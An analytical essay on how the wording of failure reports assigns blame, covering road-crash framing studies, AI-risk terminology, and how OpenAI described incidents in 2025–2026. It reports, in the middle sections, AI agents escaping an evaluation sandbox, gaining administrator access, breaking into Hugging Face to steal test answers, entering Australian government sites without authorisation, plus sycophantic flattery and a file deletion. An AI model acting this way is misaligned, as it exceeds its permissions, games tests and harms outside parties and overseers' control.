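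The same team tested whether this kind of wording affects readers. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, gave 999 people one of three reports of an invented crash. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary of the research, reproduces all three:

1. The first had the headline "Pedestrian struck and killed on east side". It called the event an "accident" and mentioned that the victim was wearing dark clothing.
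2. The second had the headline "Driver hits, kills pedestrian on east side". It called the event a "crash", made the driver the one who acted, and left out the clothing.
3. The third kept the second report's wording and added context. It was the city's eighth pedestrian death of the year, and three people had died on the same stretch of road, which had fast traffic and no streetlights to speak of.

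Readers of the second report put 30 per cent less blame on the victim than readers of the first. Hannigan (2021) writes in the Rutgers University article *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* that the third report shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road. But the questionnaire offered only "other" factors, and Gizmodo Australia pointed out that the researchers did not say exactly what those were.

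The researchers changed the word "accident", the grammar and the victim's clothing all at once, so the 30 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of the word. Part of it may be a response to evidence rather than wording, because a reader who learns that a man crossed a dark road in dark clothes has a reason to blame him a little more.

A German experiment separates these things somewhat better. In *Language Matters*, von Schneidemesser and Caviola gave each of 1,537 people one of three reports of another invented crash. The first used typical newspaper wording, including *Unfall*, the German for "accident". The second used *Kollision* and said the driver hit the pedestrian, but kept almost all the facts. The third left out a remark that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian, and added that the street had no crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit.

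| | Usual wording | Driver acts | Driver acts, plus context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame on the driver | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Blame on the pedestrian | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Blame on other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Readers who wanted no penalty for the driver | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Readers who would take away the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |

Changing the wording moved about four and a half points of blame from the pedestrian to the driver, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The pedestrian's share fell by about 9 per cent of its original size, far less than the 30 per cent in the American study. The German study did not remove a fact that counted against the victim, which may explain part of the difference. Adding context reduced the pedestrian's share by a further eleven points, more than twice the effect of wording.

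The "context" in the third report was evidence that gave readers reason to suspect the driver of speeding and reason to blame the street. The shares of blame assigned to the driver and to other factors both rose. Readers who blamed other factors mostly named things like darkness and bad weather after the first report, but more often named the street's layout and rules after the third. Support for redesigning the street changed much less than blame did, rising from 67 to 73 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

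The German study still doesn't isolate the effect of the word *Unfall* ("accident"), because the grammar changed along with it. Every group also answered a question about who was responsible "for the accident" (translated from German), which may have weakened any contrast between the words.

Single words can affect other judgements about crashes. Ralph and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, who showed people films of collisions and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit". A week later, those who had been asked the "smashed" question were also more likely to remember broken glass that had not been in the film. But "smashed" implies a violent impact, and the experiment measured speed estimates and memory, not blame. Of the wording changed in these rewritten reports, the word "accident",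 which the Associated Press rule covers, has the least evidence of an effect on blame.

Always naming the person who acted also has a drawback. Posavec reports that in 2020 Vesel criticised US Forest Service guidance that told investigators always to use active verbs for causes. Vesel thought it would lead them to blame individuals and overlook the wider circumstances. The style of an accident report can also affect the solutions readers propose, as Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) found when they compared three styles in *Accident Report Interpretation*.

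### Four reports of the same deletion

None of these experiments involved an AI system, so applying them to one means making some guesses. Suppose that a clinic manager asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to remove duplicate entries from a database. She gives it access to the live database and has no backup. The developer released the agent without a step that asks the user to confirm a deletion. The agent deletes 3,000 patient records that were not duplicates. A reporter could describe this in four ways without writing anything false:

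| Account | Report |
|---|---|
| Chance | An accident occurred on Tuesday during routine maintenance of a clinic's database. Some 3,000 patient records disappeared. |
| User | A clinic manager gave an AI agent access to a live database on Tuesday without making a backup. She lost 3,000 patient records. |
| AI system | An AI agent deleted 3,000 patient records from a clinic's database on Tuesday. It had mistaken them for duplicates. |
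| Developer's decision | A software company released an AI agent that could delete records without asking for confirmation. On Tuesday the agent deleted 3,000 patient records from a clinic's database. |

Replacing "accident" with "incident" in the report that blames chance would probably not change how preventable readers think the loss was, judging by the studies that swapped "accident" and "injury". Those studies did not measure blame. The sentence "3,000 patient records disappeared" probably matters more, because it has the same form as "the candle toppled", and the Super Bowl study suggests that readers would put more of the blame on chance. The effect could be larger here because the report mentions nobody readers could blame, but Fausey and Boroditsky did not test that.

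The report that blames the user is likely to increase the manager's share of the blame, because it makes her the one who acts and mentions a precaution she failed to take. Ralph and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed victims more after reading that the victims could have acted differently. The missing backup is also real evidence against her, just as the missing confirmation step is evidence against the developer. A reporter who includes only one of these facts will influence readers even if the verbs are neutral.

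Readers' reactions to the third report are the hardest to predict. Hannigan objects to "a car hit a person" because no reporter would write that a hammer hit someone, but she allows that self-driving cars will be different. An AI agent is closer to a self-driving car than to a hammer, since no person picked out the 3,000 records. "An AI agent deleted" is therefore accurate, and more informative than "disappeared". Readers might blame the developer, or they might blame only the software. The CBS result is weak evidence that the company's share of the blame would not rise by itself. But CBS only broadcast the show, while a developer builds the agent, so readers may see a closer connection between the developer and the harm.

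The fourth report would probably increase the blame on the developer the most, because it adds a fact about what the developer did. In the German study, facts about speeding and the missing crossing shifted more blame than the change of wording did. But those facts concerned drivers and a street, and neither crash experiment asked readers about a manufacturer, so the experiments don't show how many points of blame the missing confirmation step would add.

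An experiment could separate these effects by giving every reader the same facts about the backup and the confirmation step. It would vary only the noun ("accident" or "incident") and the subject of the main sentence (the records, the manager, the agent or the developer), which makes eight versions. Each reader would divide 100 per cent of the blame among the manager, the AI system, the developer and chance. A second experiment could keep the wording fixed and add or remove one fact at a time.

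## How AI researchers and companies have described failures since 2016

In 2016, AI researchers gave "accident" a technical meaning that placed the cause in the developer's own work. Ten years later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was explaining serious failures in terms of "incidents" and "misaligned" models, meaning models that do things their developers don't want. These statements mostly tell readers what the model did, whereas the 2016 definition leads them to look for a designer's mistake.

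### Accidents as poor design

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may come from the poor design of AI systems. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the first of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. They grouped accidents by where the designer's work goes wrong:

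1. The designer sets the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase that stands in its way. A cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of mess may switch off its own vision so that it finds none, which they call "reward hacking".
2. The designer knows the right goal but can't afford to check often whether the system is meeting it, so the system has to extrapolate from a few samples.
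3. The designer sets the right goal, but the system learns from poor data, or does something dangerous while it is still learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

In each group of accidents, a designer could have done better. Amodei and colleagues describe the results of an accident as "unexpected", but they don't treat them as bad luck or blame users.

Their groups cover only engineering, however. They leave out the manager who knowingly releases a faulty system, just as the car makers' 1924 tally left out the company that sold cars too fast for city streets. The gap is understandable, because Amodei and colleagues were choosing research problems, not judging companies. It matters more when people use the same groups to explain real harm.

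### One crash, four explanations

In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Two papers on AI risk use the crash as an example, and between them they mention four explanations:

- **A technical fault.** Early commentators blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision software.
- **The person in the car.** Uber employed an operator to take over in an emergency, and she was looking at her phone.
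- **The engineers.** According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.
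- **The managers.** Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, report that Uber's managers could check afterwards what operators had been doing but rarely did.

Federal investigators at the NTSB looked hard at Uber, but gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. They listed Uber's poor oversight, which they traced to its safety culture, as a contributing factor. Raji and Dobbe simplify this finding when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

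The NTSB also found more than one cause for a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The driver had relied too much on the Autopilot system, and Tesla's method of checking his attention, through the steering wheel, did not work well. Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads and should have expected them to fail. On this view, the crashes had more to do with missing precautions than with software error.

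Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber case to criticise the practice, already common in 2019, of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They took accidents to mean harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse to mean unethical use, most clearly by people with malicious motives, such as someone who makes a fake video to disrupt an election. They thought both words drew attention to the last step before the harm. The figure blaming drivers for 94 per cent of crashes came from the same focus on the last step.

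In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed adding a "structural" perspective to the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. It looks at the incentives and competition that make harm likely whoever is in charge. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Some structural harms involve neither an accident nor misuse. Historians still debate whether Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing governments to mobilise quickly, but if they did, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended.

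Some later writers defined "accident" in a way more favourable to developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents as unintentional failures that happen despite developers "having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". This replaces the "poor design" of an earlier definition with reasonable practice. A developer who follows reasonable practices is usually not negligent, so calling a failure an accident in this sense implies that the developer was not at fault. The same text criticises AI companies for moving fast and breaking things, and recommends staged releases and safety testing, so it doesn't treat accidents as unavoidable. But anyone who uses its definition must decide that a developer behaved reasonably before calling a failure an accident, and nobody outside the company can know that early on.

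### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger attacked the division directly. His argument in Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, concerns "x-risk", the risk that AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. It runs roughly like this:

1. Companies will probably release dangerous AI negligently, because they gain from it and other people bear much of the risk.
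2. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so "misuse" is the wrong word for what these companies would be doing.
3. They will also have had plenty of warning, so "accident" is wrong too. It makes the harm sound unpredictable and "absolves" the people who should have known better.
4. People who have only these two words will therefore misdescribe the most likely case.

Several readers disagreed with the third step. John Wentworth said he associated "accident" with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought Krueger's preferred word, "structural", was more likely to excuse everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that without the structural account,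 people would think developers only need to be more careful, and would ignore the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes gave the example of someone who accepts a dare to drive with his eyes closed and "accidentally" goes through the front door of an IKEA. He also noted that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu replied that road safety specialists were dropping the word "accident", and that a child who says "it was an accident" after breaking a vase is asking not to be blamed. Byrnes thought the child was only saying that the damage wasn't deliberate, since the parents can answer "you should have been more careful" without contradicting the child.

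Most of the Americans Girasek surveyed thought of accidents as preventable, as Wentworth and Byrnes do, but also as unpredictable, as Krueger does. The survey is only a rough guide to what people would think of an "AI accident".

Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to pairing "accident" with "misuse", rather than to either word alone, and his case is stronger here. Seb Farquhar observed that negligent but unintended harm falls between the two. Byrnes eventually agreed that "accident vs misuse" is a poor way to divide the largest AI risks. The Uber case shows the problem on a smaller scale. The engineers who turned off the brake did not misuse the car, but the word "accident" leaves out their decision.

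No replacement for "accident" satisfied everyone. Evan Murphy suggested "recklessness", but Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the term didn't apply to them. Bensinger objected to "accident" for a different reason. He thought it sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate. *Proposal*, a forum post, instead asks people to call the risk from unaligned AI a type of "accident risk", partly because an AI system "is just a machine after all". The post illustrates the idea with a poster from the US workplace safety agency.

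Meanwhile another pair of terms, "misuse" and "misalignment", was spreading. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo said that the other speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were but all included these two. He summarised misalignment as "AIs autonomously deciding to do bad things", which mentions only the AI, whereas the 2016 definition of an accident included a designer. Ngo argued for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

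### The flattering update of April 2025

Comparing what a company says with what happened requires both the company's own published explanation and an account from somebody outside it. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026, all at OpenAI, have both, in enough detail to compare sentence by sentence. Other developers had similar trouble. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during testing and that Google's Gemini broke into several systems by guessing login details.

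The earliest of the three concerned GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote "We fell short". It also said that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, "can have unintended side effects", and that one default personality can't suit 500 million people. Both claims are true, but they make the problem sound like a natural hazard of building a helpful product.

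A few days later the company published a much fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It described these steps:

1. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers to which users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to be agreed with.
2. The company's automated tests looked good, but none of those that decide on a launch measured flattery.
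3. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
4. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
5. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good numbers. "In the end, we decided to launch the model," it wrote, and called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI made itself the subject of the key sentence and gave its own release decision as the cause. It could easily have blamed users, whose thumbs-up ratings had helped produce the flattery, but it wrote that interpreting their feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

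Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had criticised the first explanation as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good report on a computer outage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules for its models have a whole section against flattery, so the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Describing the failure as a side effect or a missing test does not quite cover this point.

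### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know which model the agent ran on. Five days later OpenAI said the agent had run on OpenAI models.

OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The models were supposed to work in an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, another company's program, and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, broke in and took them. OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" and had gone to "extreme lengths" to reach a narrow goal.

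The statement presents the models as causing the break-in and OpenAI as fixing the problem. The models are the subject of almost every active verb in the description of the break-in, including "identified", "exploited", "inferred" and "searched". OpenAI is the subject of all five remedies listed afterwards, beginning with the strict controls it was putting in place.

OpenAI did acknowledge in the statement that it ran the evaluation without the filters that normally stop models from attempting dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Later in the statement, it wrote that other safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", without stating who made that decision. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this on the first day, but it presented the missing safeguards as part of a normal test method and the models' behaviour as the failure.

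The fullest outside account comes from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They used OpenAI's later disclosures to reconstruct what its staff had known and done:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent posting on a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | It did not shut anything down |
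| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Some 1,200 agents had turned Artifactory into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including passwords and ways to exploit flaws | Staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that agents had gained an administrator's powers over Artifactory | Staff applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
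| 10–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face | |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved | It shut down the research models on 23 July |

The decision to resume the tests on 7 July counts most against OpenAI. Staff knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal system, and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later. The decision doesn't show that staff expected an attack on another company, since they might have thought the agents could do harm only inside OpenAI. But nobody can blame the break-in on chance, because somebody could have stopped the tests and had good reason to.

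Nguyen and colleagues argue that model outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", and that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" hide this. They would begin an investigation with the company's decisions, because investigators who first ask why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence for it.

They are right to examine the managers' behaviour, but they overstate the general point. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, so a full explanation must also cover the models' behaviour. Part of their evidence that the break-in was foreseeable is weak. They quote OpenAI researchers who warned a security conference that attackers would soon use groups of agents on purpose, but the researchers gave that warning after the break-in, while presenting a reconstruction of it. Better evidence comes from 2016, when Amodei and colleagues, one of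 them at OpenAI, described reward hacking, which is closely related to stealing the answers to a test. Researchers had therefore foreseen this kind of behaviour, although nobody could have predicted the victim.

### How the explanation changed

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

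Most of what Nguyen and colleagues know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI and from a report by METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that worked with the company. OpenAI did eventually disclose facts that count against it. But few people read technical reports, and OpenAI's short statement about the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, again opens with the models as the subject. After giving the date and setting, it says that "OpenAI models circumvented controls" while "operating under reduced safeguards", and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The opening does not mention that staff had seen warnings and carried on.

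The METR and Redwood report also left gaps. Nguyen and colleagues note that it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether the planned remedies would be enough. An outside check on these subjects would have told the public the most about the company.

In September OpenAI published its findings on a new page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it wrote that misaligned behaviour can lead to "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated". This phrase comes closest of any in these statements to blaming chance. It fits the events of July 2026 badly, because OpenAI's staff had already seen agents get around their restrictions, share passwords and take over a system, though it is fair as a general remark about AI systems.

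The new label could also change what the public hears about. OpenAI called its agents' takeover of a German wiki forum a "misalignment", according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). People expect a company to tell the victim of a security breach promptly, but they have no such settled expectation for a misalignment, which sounds like a research finding.

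OpenAI's critics have given it one word it did not use in its first statement. Nguyen and colleagues complain that AI companies describe the agents as "rogue", but the word does not appear in OpenAI's statement of 21 July. Neither do "accident", "mistake" and "inadvertently". Journalists supplied some of these:

- Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) also reported that OpenAI said its models had "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face.
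- Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed "went rogue" to the company. She also quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said only, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models."
- The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) did the same in its headline.

OpenAI described the events as something the models did, and reporters chose the vivid word for it. Similarly, car makers influenced which causes newspapers reported, but people outside the industry were already using the word "accident".

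### The Australian websites

While reviewing its records after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its models had also entered Australian government websites in June. One was a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The models got into a section that held private files but did not reach individuals' medical records. They also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria.

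OpenAI learned of the suspected breaches in mid-August. It told the Medicare agency on 10 September by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breaches public two weeks later and called them "obviously unacceptable".

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), writing that "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to". In the next sentence it admitted that it had also responded badly. OpenAI is the subject of the sentence where it accepts fault for reporting the intrusion badly, but in the sentence about the intrusion itself it appears only as the owner of the models. It went on to call the intrusion "a new kind of cyber incident which represents an emerging global challenge".

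Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to Australian lawmakers on 6 October in slightly different wording. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the models had acted in ways they "were not directed to", and that this "should not have happened". The earlier phrase, "not authorised", meant that the models lacked permission to be there, while "not directed" means that nobody at OpenAI told them to go. The new wording clears the staff of ordering the intrusion, but the complaint was that they had let it happen and then told the government late. Nobody had accused them of ordering it.

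Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report OpenAI's public statement that it had since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and that its new monitoring would have detected the intrusion and alerted someone to review it. These details bear on the cause because a company could have decided to take both measures before June.

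### Who acts in the statements

| Statement | Who acts in the key sentence | Cause given | Decision to release or run the model | What the outside account adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2 May 2025 | OpenAI | Its own decision, along with faults in training and testing | Named, and called "the wrong call" | Adler: the flattery broke OpenAI's published rules |
| Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | The models | The models' pursuit of a test score; a flaw in another company's software | Mentioned as a normal test method | Nguyen and colleagues: staff had seen warnings since May and resumed the tests |
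| Hugging Face, August 2026 | The models | Misaligned models with reduced safeguards | Mentioned without saying who reduced them | Axios: OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others |
| Australia, 28 September 2026 | The models; OpenAI for the late response | Models going beyond what they were allowed to do | Only as the setting, "internal training and evaluation" | Smalley and Greig: the government learned of it almost three months later |

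Of these statements, only the remark about what developers "may not have anticipated" leans towards blaming chance. None blames a user, but in the Hugging Face and Australian cases OpenAI was running the models itself and had no customer to blame.

The 2026 statements mostly describe the AI system as the one that acts. Car makers had no equivalent, because nobody in 1924 would have believed that a car had chosen to hit a pedestrian. An AI agent does select its own steps, so the description is accurate, though incomplete. Companies that write "our models" also admit more than car makers did when they blamed a "careless pedestrian", because they identify whose product did the harm. But the statements tend to leave out the decisions about the product. Whether this leads readers to blame the company less is unknown, because the wording experiments did not test sentences about AI.

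The word "rogue" could matter if it moved from headlines into legal argument. An employer usually has to answer for harm that employees do to outsiders in the course of their work, but often not for harm an employee does while pursuing his own business. A company whose AI agent did an assigned task badly resembles an employer in the first case, but saying that the agent "went rogue" makes the same facts sound more like the second.

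Sometimes the apology appears in the model's own output. In November 2026 a law professor asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's subsequent output: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Pittsburgh's managers also used the word "carelessness" in 1907, but about the men who were hurt. The table omits Claude's sentence because it is a model's output and not a statement by Anthropic, but a professor who receives it may feel that somebody has already accepted the blame.

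Three incidents at one company can't show how often AI developers assign blame. The choice of incidents also favours companies that publish long explanations. A developer that said nothing about a failure would not appear in the table, and OpenAI's candour about GPT-4o appears only because the company chose to write a second post.

### What companies can say for themselves

Companies often don't know at first what happened. OpenAI labelled its July findings preliminary and promised a report. When other AI executives demanded more detail, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a thorough review was under way. Its caution was reasonable. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved in the break-in, but Nguyen and colleagues report that the company found one more saved version of a research model still running the next day.

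Uncertainty doesn't justify silence, though. OpenAI delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give a full account, but later said that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Uncertainty also doesn't explain the choice of who acts in a sentence. On 21 July the company was still learning what its models had done, but it already knew that it had chosen to run them without the usual safeguards.

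Liability is a more serious constraint. After the Hugging Face break-in, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries into OpenAI. Opponents can quote a company's admissions against it in court, so its lawyers have reason to prefer "the models circumvented controls" to "we ignored a warning". OpenAI took little legal risk when it admitted making a bad decision about GPT-4o, because it had already withdrawn the update and the main complaint was that the product had become annoying and possibly unhealthy.

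OpenAI wrote very differently about an earlier version of the same model in response to a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, before the flattering update came out, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued, blaming the product's design and OpenAI's haste in releasing it. In its answer to the court that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his death was due at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT, which included breaking its terms of use. OpenAI was blaming the user, though six months earlier it had written that interpreting users' feedback was its own responsibility.

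In its court filing, the company used "misuse" differently from the way researchers use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest cases of misuse involve malice, but a distressed teenager who talks to a chatbot against its terms is not acting out of malice. The filing is a poor guide to what the company believes, though, because defendants commonly raise every defence they have.

Users sometimes cause the harm. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write thousands of fraudulent emails, a report that leaves out either the criminal or the developer is incomplete. What the developer knew about such fraud and which safeguards it chose still matter, just as a drunk driver's guilt did not settle whether the car's steering column should have been designed to collapse in a crash.

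## Reporting rules in aviation, nuclear power and automated driving

Aviation regulators define both "accident" and "incident", so an airline can't choose which word its official reports use for a crash. Nuclear power has a similar rule, and automated driving has had one since 2021. In all three fields the term depends mainly on how serious the event was, so people can use it without first deciding who was to blame. That avoids the argument over what "accident" implies, but a company can still use the correct term and leave out what its own product did.

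### "Accident" and "incident" in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international definitions in Annex 13 to the treaty on civil aviation. *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, quotes the opening of the definition of "accident". An accident is an occurrence between the time someone boards an aircraft to fly and the time everyone has left it, in which someone dies or is seriously hurt, the aircraft is seriously damaged, or the aircraft is missing or out of reach. An incident is any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety.

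The American rule, eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, is nearly the same but has no clause about missing aircraft. Most of its text consists of thresholds:

- **Death** counts if it comes within 30 days.
- **Serious injury** includes more than 48 hours in hospital, most broken bones, harm to an internal organ, and burns over more than 5 per cent of the body.
- **Substantial damage** means damage that affects the aircraft's strength or the way it flies and would normally need a major repair. Dented skin, one failed engine, and damage to tyres, brakes or landing gear do not count.

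If an airliner lands so hard that its landing gear buckles, but nobody is hurt and nothing else breaks, the landing is an incident. It is an accident if a passenger breaks a leg, even though the pilot made the same mistake. BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken From ICAO Annex 13*, a Maltese government summary, includes a note that the difference between an accident and a "serious incident" (a near miss) "lies only in the result".

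These definitions do not require the harm to be unintended, unforeseen, unpreventable or nobody's fault, which are the four everyday meanings of "accident". French investigators published an accident report on the 2015 Germanwings crash, although they found that the co-pilot had deliberately flown the plane into a mountain. Malaysia declared the loss of flight MH370 an accident under Annex 13 when nobody knew what had happened to it.

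Annex 13 also requires independent government investigators, not the airline or the manufacturer, to run the investigation. Manufacturers still take part. In the United States, the NTSB lets a plane maker's engineers help gather facts because they know the aircraft best, but the Board's own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, the investigating state sends ICAO a data report that gives the event's class and a category, such as mid-air collision. The category describes what happened to the aircraft, so an investigator can fill it in without deciding whether the pilot or the plane was at fault. By contrast, a reporter who put "jaywalking" on the car makers' form in 1924 was already blaming the pedestrian.

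Aviation is therefore good evidence that the word "accident" does not prevent scrutiny. Indonesia's accident report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in 2018, listed the design of Boeing's flight-control software among the contributing factors. The comparison with roads is rough, though. Air crashes are rare and often kill many people at once, so governments would probably investigate them thoroughly under any name. Investigators also know the legal definition, while someone reading about a car "accident" in a newspaper has only the everyday meaning to rely on.

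The legal definition of "accident" doesn't apply throughout the American regulations. In another part, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, "accident" includes "incident". Anyone who compares two official counts of accidents has to check which definition each is based on.

### The nuclear event scale

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to design a common scale for nuclear events. Its purpose, according to IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009), was to communicate how much an event matters for safety. A leaflet, IAEA's *INES*, gives the levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below:

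| Level | Name | General term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety significance | Deviation |
| 1 | Anomaly | Incident |
| 2 | Incident | Incident |
| 3 | Serious incident | Incident |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Accident |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Accident |
| 6 | Serious accident | Accident |
| 7 | Major accident | Accident |

On the international scale for nuclear events, an incident becomes an accident at level 4. "Accident" is therefore the more serious word, as it is in aviation. NHTSA's 1997 campaign recommended replacing "accident" with "incident", which in either of these fields would have made the event sound less serious.

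The country where the event happens assigns the level, not the IAEA. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't require plant operators to use the scale, but it has promised to send the IAEA a rating for any event at level 2 or above, and for lesser events that attract international attention.

Ratings can change as information comes in. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency rated the Fukushima Daiichi disaster three times. On 12 March it provisionally rated the first damaged reactor 4, an accident with "local consequences", the same day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. On 18 March it raised the rating to 5 for three reactors. On 12 April it rated the whole disaster 7, the same as Chernobyl, although it estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material.

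The agency had a reasonable explanation, because Level 7 depends on how much radioactive material escapes and nobody could measure that in the first days. But France's regulator, much further away, had publicly rated Fukushima a 6 by the middle of March. The Japanese agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Japan replaced it with a separate regulator in 2012. The early ratings don't prove that the agency was protecting the industry, but using a fixed scale can't remove that suspicion when the people who apply it have an interest in a low rating.

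### What counts as a crash for an automated car

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies that make or run automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a human driver to pay attention the whole time.

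The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and makes another car hit a wall. The company has to report if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and the result was serious enough:

| Result | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
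|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage only, above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Property damage only, $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month, but only if the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

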